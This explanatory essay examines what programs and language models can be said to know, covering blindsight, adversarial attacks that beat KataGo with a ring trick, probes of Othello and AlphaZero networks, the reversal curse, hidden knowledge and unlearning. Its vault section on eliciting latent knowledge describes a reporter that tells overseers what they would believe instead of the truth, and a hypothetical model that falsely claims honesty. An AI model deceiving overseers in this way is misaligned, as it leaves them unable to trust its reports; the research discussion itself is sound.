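But observers run into the same contradiction when they think about the sentence "Somebody knows that this sentence is false." So the paradox restricts every definition of knowledge that has to apply to sentences about that same knowledge, whether a machine or an observer gives the definition. Many logicians respond by treating "knows" as an operator, which attaches directly to a sentence, instead of a predicate, which attaches to the sentence's name or number. Grim argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that this change alone is not enough to avoid the paradox. Either way, D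 does not undermine the claim that a program knows a pixel is bright.

### Two meanings of "conscious"

The members of the list often disagreed because they meant different things by "conscious". In 1995, Ned Block, who had earlier imagined the machine with the enormous table, distinguished two meanings of the word. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you see red or have a toothache.

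Usually the two go together. Someone who sees a red traffic light has an experience of red and can also stop, mention the light or infer that the cars on the other road are about to move. To suggest that they can come apart, Block described a person deep in conversation who suddenly notices, at noon, that a drill has been running outside for some time. Perhaps the person had been hearing the noise all along, but it became available for thought and speech only at noon. (Others would say that the person did not hear it until then.)

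Access consciousness is close to what the functional test measures, but it requires more. The tomato sorter can use the red value to move a gate, but not to reason or to say anything. A program that stored the result and let many routines use it would be a little closer to access consciousness. We can't tell from how either program uses the value whether there is anything it is like to be that program. Searle's room and McCarthy's thermostat leave the same question open.

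### Blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex often leaves people blind in part of their vision. In 1974, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who could not see most of the left side of his visual field after an operation on the right side of his brain. They asked him to point at spots of light there, and to guess whether a line was vertical or horizontal and whether a shape was an X or an O. He said he saw nothing and was only guessing. Yet he was usually right when the shapes were large enough, and the results astonished him. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

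In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey tested another patient, G.Y., without relying on his description of what he saw. On each of 200 trials, he had to decide whether a faint pattern had appeared in his blind field, then bet either a small or a larger sum on his answer. He was right about 70% of the time. Someone who was only guessing would do that well less than once in ten million such experiments. But he placed the larger bet on only about half of his right answers.

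With a 70% chance of being right, he should have placed the larger bet every time. If a £1 bet wins or loses £1, its average return is 0.7 × £1 − 0.3 × £1, or 40p. A 50p bet returns only 20p on average. So he used the information from his eyes to decide about the pattern but made little use of it when betting. Whether he knew the pattern was there depends on which task the tester counts.

The tester also helps by asking "X or O?", which leaves the patient only one bit to supply. Without such a question, patients rarely use the information. Block pointed out that a thirsty blindsight patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. Blindsight is not a clear case of access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness, because the patient lacks most of both. For a clear case, Block imagined a "superblindsight" patient who learns to guess without prompting. He would just know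 that there was an X on the left, though he would have no visual experience of it.

Critics have questioned whether blindsight patients are really unaware. In 1983, John Campion and colleagues suggested that light might scatter inside the eye and reach the working part of the visual field, or that some of the visual cortex might have survived. Weiskrantz tested the first suggestion using the eye's natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. D.B. could not detect light that fell on the blind spot, but he could detect it close by. Scattered light should have helped him equally in both places.

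A more persistent objection is that the patients see faintly and are cautious about calling it seeing. Resch's program shows how this could work. Given two patches with red values of 90 and 60, it classifies both as not bright because neither value is above 128. A second routine that compares the two values will still pick the first patch as brighter every time. The computer doesn't need two kinds of vision to do this, because both routines use the same numbers and differ only in the rule they apply. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is degraded conscious vision of roughly this kind. Morten Overgaard and colleagues had earlier asked a patient to rate her experience on a scale from none to clear, instead of asking only whether she saw anything, and found that her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported.

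The bets don't settle the matter, because someone who dislikes losing money might bet low despite having a faint impression. But a 1997 study of G.Y. by Paul Azzopardi and Cowey found that caution alone could not explain the difference between his forced choices and his reports. Patients also differ, and some may see faintly while others see nothing.

Even on the critics' account, people can use information well in one task while sincerely denying that they have it, so success at a task is weak evidence of awareness in a system unlike us. This doesn't show that a program which uses information is unaware of it. D.B. could at least tell the experimenters that he saw nothing, and they had good reason to take him seriously because he described the other half of the room well.

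### From knowledge to moral status

Within a day, the list was discussing whether people owe anything to a program that knows something. Clark had suggested that pain is easy to program. In his example, a program devotes more of its computing power to changing the number in a certain register as that number gets closer to some integer P. If the number reaches P, the program stops all other work until it has moved the number away. Telmo Menezes asked whether anyone who wrote such a program and set the number to P would be guilty of torture. Clark agreed that this followed but called the conclusion bizarre. He took it to show that people should not make moral judgements about a thing's consciousness while ignoring how intelligently it behaves. Another member asked whether two magnets feel pain when someone pushes their north poles together.

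The program might well know, in the functional sense, that its number is close to P, since it uses this fact to decide how hard to work. But torture requires suffering, so the program would have to be conscious and its experience would have to be unpleasant. Its knowledge doesn't imply that it is conscious unless consciousness simply consists in using information. Nor does being conscious imply that its experience is unpleasant, since a being might experience colours all day and not mind any of them. Resch raised a version of this worry when he asked how anyone could tell a program in pain near P from one in bliss far from it. Clark said that behaviour would show the difference, because actions minimise pain and maximise bliss. But moving away from P would both minimise pain and maximise bliss, so this behaviour wouldn't distinguish the two programs.

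Some philosophers think that consciousness consists of making information widely available within a system. If they are right, a program that knew many things and could use each of them to reason, report and plan might be conscious. That would be a reason to take its treatment seriously, though a program that only sorts tomatoes would still fall far short. Others hold that a being can have interests without feeling anything, if it has goals of its own that people can frustrate. On that view, knowledge is part of what makes a program an agent, but the program must also want something.

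Nor does moral status require much knowledge. A newborn baby knows very little, and it is wrong to hurt one.

A program's knowledge can create duties to people. If a hospital monitor has registered that a patient has stopped breathing, the hospital can't claim that it had no way of finding out. The duty is to the patient, so nobody has to decide whether the monitor is conscious before responding.

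Knowledge also affects what can harm a being that can suffer. A dog that recognises the road to the vet may be miserable for the whole drive, while a dog that doesn't will enjoy the ride until the car stops.

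## Game-playing networks whose knowledge shows in their moves

Anyone who reads Resch's program can see what it does with the pixel. The best programs for playing Go are much harder to read, because their choices depend on millions of numbers set by training. In 2021, a researcher challenged readers of an online forum to know everything about Go that the best Go program knows. Many readers thought this was impossible, and some objected that nobody had said what it means for a Go program to know something.

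One reader suggested that people know what the program knows if they can predict all its moves. But a second copy of the program could do that, and so could someone who worked through its calculations by hand without learning anything about Go. Another reader pointed out that much of what the program has learned might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with no simpler description. A third was fairly confident that the best programs at least know who is likely to win in many typical positions and whether a given move kills a particular group of stones, though the claim about killing groups soon needed qualifying.

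### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, and dead if its owner can't save it. The player who controls more of the board wins, so misjudging one large group can lose the game.

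KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network estimates the player's chance of winning and gives a probability for each possible move. A search then uses these numbers to look ahead. With 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much it searches, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes training a second program to beat KataGo. This attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

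The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo's scoring rules gave it no points for areas that still contained the attacker's stray stones. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, so these wins are weak evidence that KataGo misunderstood Go. The team then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and trained another attacker.

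| KataGo's search per move | Games | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1,000,000 visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the passing fix in the first two rows but not in the last two. The new attacker is a poor Go player. It lost to a novice on the team and ranked as a beginner after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

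The attacker wins by making a small group that looks dead and letting KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a closed ring, which the attacker slowly encloses from outside and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. According to Wang and colleagues, even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the moves that would save the ring.

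People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games, then won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on the server. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost anyone.

### What KataGo knew about life and death

KataGo had winning moves in these games and didn't play them, so by Newell's principle of rationality it did not know that they would win. But it still seems to know something about life and death, because no program could beat professionals without judging most groups correctly.

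Wang and colleagues narrowed the problem down with pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two, so that the ring was complete in one and had a gap in the other. The gap did not change which groups were alive or what the best next moves were, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. KataGo therefore failed the kind of trial that Harding and Sharadin recommend.

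KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is alive, which fails on some larger groups. For example, a local method might move along a group stone by stone, adding up the empty points beside it. On a line of stones with three adjacent empty points, it stops at the far end with a total of 3. A ring has no end, and a method that checks only neighbouring stones can't detect when it is back where it started. On a ring with three adjacent empty points, its total would be 6 after two laps and 30 after ten, so it would rate a ring that is about to die as very safe. KataGo's network may compute something different, but its mistakes resemble this one.

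So for most groups, KataGo knows whether they are alive, but it seems not to have the general rule for deciding this. A beginner knows the rule but still misjudges many groups.

Arguably, KataGo does have the rule, because its search follows the rules of capture exactly, and these determine the fate of every group, just as a stored number determines its factors. With enough searching, KataGo could work out that the ring was in danger. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move after 1,600 visits and let it search further. It chose a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. In five harder positions, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. As with factoring, the amount of work the program needs is more informative than a yes-or-no answer about whether it knows.

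### Three attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's training included a small number of games that started from positions with rings. This soon made it almost immune to the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. In one of these two, an attacker looked for weaknesses in KataGo and KataGo then trained against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

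| Defence | KataGo's visits | Games a newly trained ring attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, up to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks used the same trick, varying only the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against all of them in much the same way. KataGo learned to beat the rings it had practised on, which suggests that practice mainly taught it more correct verdicts rather than the rule. But it also gained something more general. Another attacker, trained from an early starting point against the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

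The vision transformer's losses are also evidence that convolutional networks don't cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

### A board inside a network

Unlike KataGo's network, the one that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied in *Emergent World Representations* was never given the board. They trained it on Othello, in which players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

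The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "D3, C5". It was not given the rules, or even the fact that C4 is next to C5. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers trained it without any games that began with C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games, the rate was still only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised the games.

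Li and colleagues trained probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small model that learns to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity, in this case whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares.

This doesn't yet show that the network had worked out the board. The list of moves determines the board, and a sufficiently powerful probe could do the working out itself. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on a network with random settings, and it was wrong about roughly 26% of squares. Since the probes were equally powerful, the difference must come from what the trained network had done with the moves. (Similar reasoning showed that the secret came from Alice and not from the knowledge extractor.)

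Even so, a network might contain a good representation of the board without using it. To test this, the researchers changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square, then let the network finish its calculation. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the first disc were white, the move would be illegal unless it trapped something in another direction. So if the network uses its representation of the board, changing the first disc's colour there should remove the move from its predictions.

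In 1,000 such trials, the researchers compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The average was 2.68 errors per trial without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those boards. The probe had learned only about colours, not legal moves, so the results are hard to explain unless the network uses its internal board to choose moves.

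Simple probes, which can only add up weighted signals, had error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because the probes were used to detect whether each disc is black or white, while the network records whether it belongs to the player about to move. Write m = 1 if a disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and t = 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A probe that only adds can't calculate this product, but it can read m directly. So a tester can miss information in a network by looking for it in a form the network doesn't use.

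### Information that can be read but isn't used

The untrained Othello network contains readable information that it doesn't use. A probe of the network gets 26% of squares wrong, compared with 47% for always answering "empty", so it recovers quite a lot about the board. It can do this because even random calculations preserve some trace of the moves that went in. But 93% of the untrained network's top predictions were illegal, so by the functional test it knows nothing about the board.

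KataGo's trained network chooses moves and also predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo uses these ownership predictions only to help with training, not when it plays. Editing the predictions would therefore not change its moves, but editing the earlier calculations that produce them might, because the network also uses those calculations to choose moves.

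Researchers often say that a network like the one trained on Othello has a "world model". *MetaOthello* (2026) reports growing agreement that the term means an internal representation from which someone could reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. A network can meet that definition whether or not it uses the information. To show that it knows the board in the functional sense, researchers also need experiments like those in which Li and colleagues changed single squares.

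### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from it that people didn't already have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and knowledge as information that somebody can use to solve a task, which is nearly the functional test. They also require that someone be able to teach the concept to another player, which the functional test does not.

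The researchers compare the line of play AlphaZero chooses in a position with worse lines it considered. For each position along a line, the network's activity is a long list of numbers. The researchers look for a set of weights that scores the activity along the chosen line higher than the activity along the worse ones, while using as few of the numbers as possible. These weights represent a candidate concept, perhaps something like "gain space on both sides of the board".

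To check whether a candidate concept was teachable, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving that concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, because the network's activity during human games could account for them at least as well as its activity during AlphaZero's own games.

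Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's answers and afterwards tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with its bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn's advance weakens the black king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the four new ones.

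The results are encouraging, but the study was very small. Each grandmaster answered only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the percentages amount to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. The new puzzles might also have been easier, or the grandmasters might have picked up AlphaZero's general style instead of particular concepts. Schut and colleagues checked the second possibility for the computer student by training it on random positions for comparison, and it learned less from those, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

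Teaching from AlphaZero's moves showed that they contained something another player could use. Whether AlphaZero itself uses a concept is a separate question. To test this, the researchers strengthened a concept in the network's activity, and the network then solved more puzzles involving that concept. But they ran this experiment on concepts people had already named, not on the new ones.

In the discussion of the Go challenge, a reader had asked whether anyone could compress a program's knowledge into a one-year training course for professionals. The grandmasters' puzzles are a small part of such a course. Knowledge that nobody can teach would still count under the functional test, since a program can win games with it, but it is much less useful to people who hope to learn from the program or check what it is doing.

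### The diamond in the vault

Li and colleagues could train their probe because they knew the colour of every square. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked what to do when a program may know things that nobody can check. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by controlling the vault's many devices. A predictor in the system takes a plan of action and predicts what the security camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that end with the diamond in place. But some plans may end with the diamond gone and the camera showing a false picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor presumably has to work out that someone will tamper with the camera. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering,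 though nothing in the video reveals it.

The obvious remedy is to train another part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter can draw on all the predictor's internal calculations. People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator translates what the predictor has worked out about the diamond into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

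| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters differ only in the third case. People can't knowingly include undetectable fakes in the training examples, because they can't recognise them. If one slips in by accident, they will label it "Yes", which rewards the human simulator. If they make no mistakes, both reporters get perfect marks, so the training doesn't favour the honest one. Asking the reporter whether it is telling the truth doesn't help. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical language model that always says what its questioner is most likely to believe. When the questioner asks whether it is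 now completely honest, it says yes.

The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describe one that uses pairs of situations with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, while a direct translator can give different ones, so the training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn the reward by changing its answers according to something irrelevant, such as the weather outside the vault.

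One might also doubt that the predictor knows about the tampering. It could have learned that a certain sequence of actions leads to a picture of a diamond without representing why, much as Block's machine stores replies without working them out. An experiment like the one on the Othello network could settle this. If researchers changed the predictor's internal record of the tampering and the predicted video changed to match, the predictor would be using that information. But they would first have to find the record, and they have no reliable labels for undetectable tampering to train a probe on.

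### Where the problem stands in 2026

Researchers are now trying several ways to work around the missing labels, mostly with language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking for the answers an ideal evaluator would want. This might lead the model to use knowledge that ordinary evaluators can't check. But the training can't include an ideal evaluator, so the result depends on how the model generalizes from the evaluators it was trained under.

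*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside a model to report what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026) looks for internal features that seem to carry an answer, then uses causal tests to separate real knowledge from accidental correlations. It reports finding such knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. This method is useful for catching a model that withholds an answer somebody can check. The vault case is harder, because researchers can calculate such a success rate only when they have the right answers.

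ARC has turned to a more general approach. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 announcement by its executive director, describes an attempt to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour, well enough to predict that behaviour without just running them. Applied to the vault, such an explanation might show whether a reporter gets the training questions right by using the predictor's information or by imitating a human viewer, and so whether it would fail when the camera footage is false. The plan assumes that every pattern in a network's behaviour has an explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which the director thinks is less likely than not. The director puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10%.

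## Language models that can use a fact in some tasks and not in others

Researchers can teach a language model an invented fact, such as one about a composer or a birthday, and then test which questions it can answer. The results are often uneven. A model may answer one question about the fact correctly almost every time but do no better than chance on another that most people would consider the same question.

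### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) made up facts about people who don't exist. For thirty people the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For thirty others the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The researchers worded each fact in thirty ways, always in the same order. They then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these sentences, which means they trained the finished model a little further. Finally, they asked about each fact in both directions, using wordings the model had not seen.

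| Order in training | Correct when the question gives the name | Correct when the question gives the description |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the other direction, the model got almost nothing right. A wrong answer can hide partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also checked the probability the model assigned to the right name, and found it was no higher than for a random name from the training set. They call this failure the reversal curse. It also affected Llama, a family of models from Meta, and it persisted when the training data included other facts in both orders, which might have taught a model the pattern.

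The models can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when "A is B" is in the prompt. For example, a model can work out who the composer is if the prompt contains the sentence about Uriah Hawthorne. It has difficulty only with facts that it has to recall from training.

To see whether the same thing happens with real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It identified a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent from each pair and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they counted a success if any of ten attempts was right. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. (Few people could name her son either, but most of them couldn't have named Tom Cruise's mother in the first place.)

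This second test is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what texts GPT-4 had learned from. OpenAI may also have trained it to avoid giving out information about private individuals. But Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why the order matters

A typical language model learns to predict each word in a text from the words before it by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. When it trains on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", it gets better at predicting the title from the name, but gets no practice at predicting the name from the title. Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest that this training changes the model's internal activity when it reads "Uriah Hawthorne", so that the activity carries information about the music, but leaves its activity when it reads "Abyssal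 Melodies" mostly unchanged.

In principle, the first kind of prediction is enough to work out the second, by Bayes' theorem:

P(name | title) = P(title | name) × P(name) / P(title)

Someone could do roughly this by asking the model about each name in turn until it mentioned *Abyssal Melodies*. With thirty invented people, that would take at most thirty questions, as long as the model could answer them. So the information stored in the model may determine the answer to the reversed question, much as a number determines its factors, but the model lacks a quick way to find it.

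Other kinds of training reduce the problem, as we would expect if this explanation is right. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model that was trained to fill gaps in texts and so had practice at using the words on both sides. On reversed questions like those Berglund and colleagues used, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text once forwards and once backwards, keeping chosen phrases such as names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than models trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computation.

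A simpler remedy is to include both orders of a fact in the training text. The web already states well-known facts in both orders, so the curse should mostly affect obscure ones. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, so its 33% result is no guide to what current models can do. The experiments with invented facts remain more relevant, because they test what a model learns from one sentence under one kind of training.

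### Reciting a biography and answering questions about it

A model can fail even when the question follows the same order as the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this by controlling everything that a model read. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, and worked for Meta Platforms. They trained small models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half, whose biographies the models had read but about whom they had seen no questions.

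A model trained on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. A model trained on five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences shuffled, answered 96.6%.

Allen-Zhu and Li explained the difference by using probes to try to read each person's employer from the model's internal activity at several points in the biography. In the model that had seen one biography per person, a probe was right only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model seemed to have learned that a person with this birth date, home town and university worked for Meta, without connecting the employer to Anya's name. In the other model, a probe could read nearly every detail as soon as the name had appeared.

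Many people know a song in the first way. They can recall a line in the third verse only by singing from the beginning. If someone starts them off, they sing the line correctly, and since the earlier verses don't contain it, the singer must have supplied it. Similarly, by the functional test, the first model knows where Anya worked when the task is to complete her biography, but not when the task is to answer a question about it.

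Allen-Zhu and Li gave the first model plenty of practice with questions during fine-tuning and tried many fine-tuning methods, but none extracted the information reliably. When they mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, alongside one biography of each person, accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6%. How a model stores a fact seems to depend on how it has to use the fact while learning it.

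### Using a fact for something else

In the next part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li started with models that could state almost everyone's birth date and asked questions that depended on it, such as whether Anya was born in an even-numbered month. A person would recall that she was born in October, the tenth month, and say yes. They fine-tuned the models on such questions about some of the people and tested them on others. Some models learned to give the answer immediately. Others also saw examples with a written-out step, called a chain of thought, that stated the relevant fact ("October") before the answer.

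One task used an invented ranking of 100 university subjects, from least to most lucky. To say which of two people had studied the luckier subject, a model had to recall both subjects and compare their places in the ranking.

| Question | People in the fine-tuning examples | Correct by guessing | Correct when answering at once | Correct after writing the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was she born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
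| Was she born in an even month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was she born later in the year than another person? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Did she study a luckier subject than another person? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

There are only twelve months to sort into odd and even, so 10,000 examples should be far more than enough. Practice with written-out facts didn't help much when the model later had to answer immediately, raising its score on the last question only from 53.9% to 55.0%.

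The accuracy of the written facts accounts for most of the remaining errors. In the first row, the model wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. If it always answered correctly after writing the right month, and guessed after writing a wrong one, it would score

91.0% + 9.0% × 0.5 = 95.5%

Its actual score was 94.2%. So once the right month was on the page, the model nearly always used it correctly.

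Allen-Zhu and Li call the written fact a "hint", but the model writes it during the test, and the tester only allows it the space to do so. This is like letting a person use scratch paper in an exam, which is much less help than telling someone the combination of a safe. The model knows whether Anya was born in an even month only if it can write down her birth month first, though even without that step it may be able to say that she was born in October.

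Allen-Zhu and Li found the same weakness in GPT-4. When they asked it to compare the birth dates of celebrities without writing the dates first, it was right 71.1% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910, which is barely better than chance. Yet it could state the birth dates of the people in these tests 99% of the time.

They also confirmed the reversal curse in models trained only on the biographies. When a question gave all the other details and asked for the person's first name, accuracy was near zero, unless some of the details had come before the name in training. Similarly, GPT-4 could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8%.

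GPT-4 did better with the Bible, because Bible verses have numbers. To find the verse before a given one, it wrote down the verse's number, say 9:5, subtracted one, and recalled the text of 9:4. This worked because texts on the web sometimes put the number before the verse and sometimes after it. A model can therefore use written reasoning to make up for a missing connection if enough other connections exist. Many models since GPT-4 reason at length before they answer, so users may see fewer of these failures even if the models can still recall the stored facts directly in only one direction.

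### Right answers that never come out

People sometimes have a word on the tip of the tongue. They can't produce it, but they recognise it as soon as somebody says it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for something similar in three fairly small models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They define how well a model knows the answer to a question by a ratio:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

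For example, the pairs for the capital of France include Paris with London and Paris with New York. If every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, K is 1 and the model knows the answer perfectly. (The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used one wording each.)

K depends on where the scores come from. One external score is the probability that the model will write a given answer. Another is the probability that it will respond "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe that reads the model's activity as it processes the question and the answer. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

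The researchers used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question they collected 1,000 answers from the model, and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma's scores were as follows:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
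|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. K is the fraction of these pairs in which the right answer scores higher. K is 3/8 when the score is the model's probability of writing the answer, 5/8 when it is the model's probability of calling the answer correct, and 8/8 when it comes from the probe.

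Across all three models and all four kinds of question, the probe gave a higher average K than either kind of external score. The average gap was 40% of the best external result, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

The probe is unlikely to have supplied the answers itself, because it only adds up weighted signals, and the researchers trained it on other questions and removed overlapping facts. It also learned mostly from right answers that the model gave readily. If it had merely learned to spot such answers, it would have given low scores to the right answers that the model failed to produce.

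I think the word "perfectly" overstates the result, though. The probe ranked the answers correctly, but with little confidence. Its score estimates the probability that an answer is right, and "Volvo" got only 8%, just ahead of "BMW Group". A perfect ranking is also stronger evidence when there are more different wrong answers. A random ranking would put the right answer first one time in a hundred if there were 99 wrong answers, but one time in five if there were four.

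The test also supplies the answer, just as someone does by asking whether 8051 is the product of 83 and 97. And a probe may read information that the model doesn't use, as with the untrained Othello network. The second external score is better evidence of use, since the model itself outputs "True" or "False". This score gave a higher K than the probability of writing the answer in every setting, so these models could often recognise answers that they were unlikely to give.

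Together, the model and the probe can use some of the hidden information. When the model wrote its most likely answer, word by word, it was right 21.2% of the time. When the probe picked from the 1,000 answers, it was right 23.7% of the time, and it would have been right 32.0% of the time if the right answer had always been among them.

### Facts that come back after unlearning

Developers sometimes want a model to forget something, such as private data or dangerous technical information. They can train it further until it stops giving the right answers, a process researchers call unlearning. The information may then be gone from the weights, or it may still be there but no longer affect the output.

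Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with the same measure that told us how much a camera's memory carries about a set of keys:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

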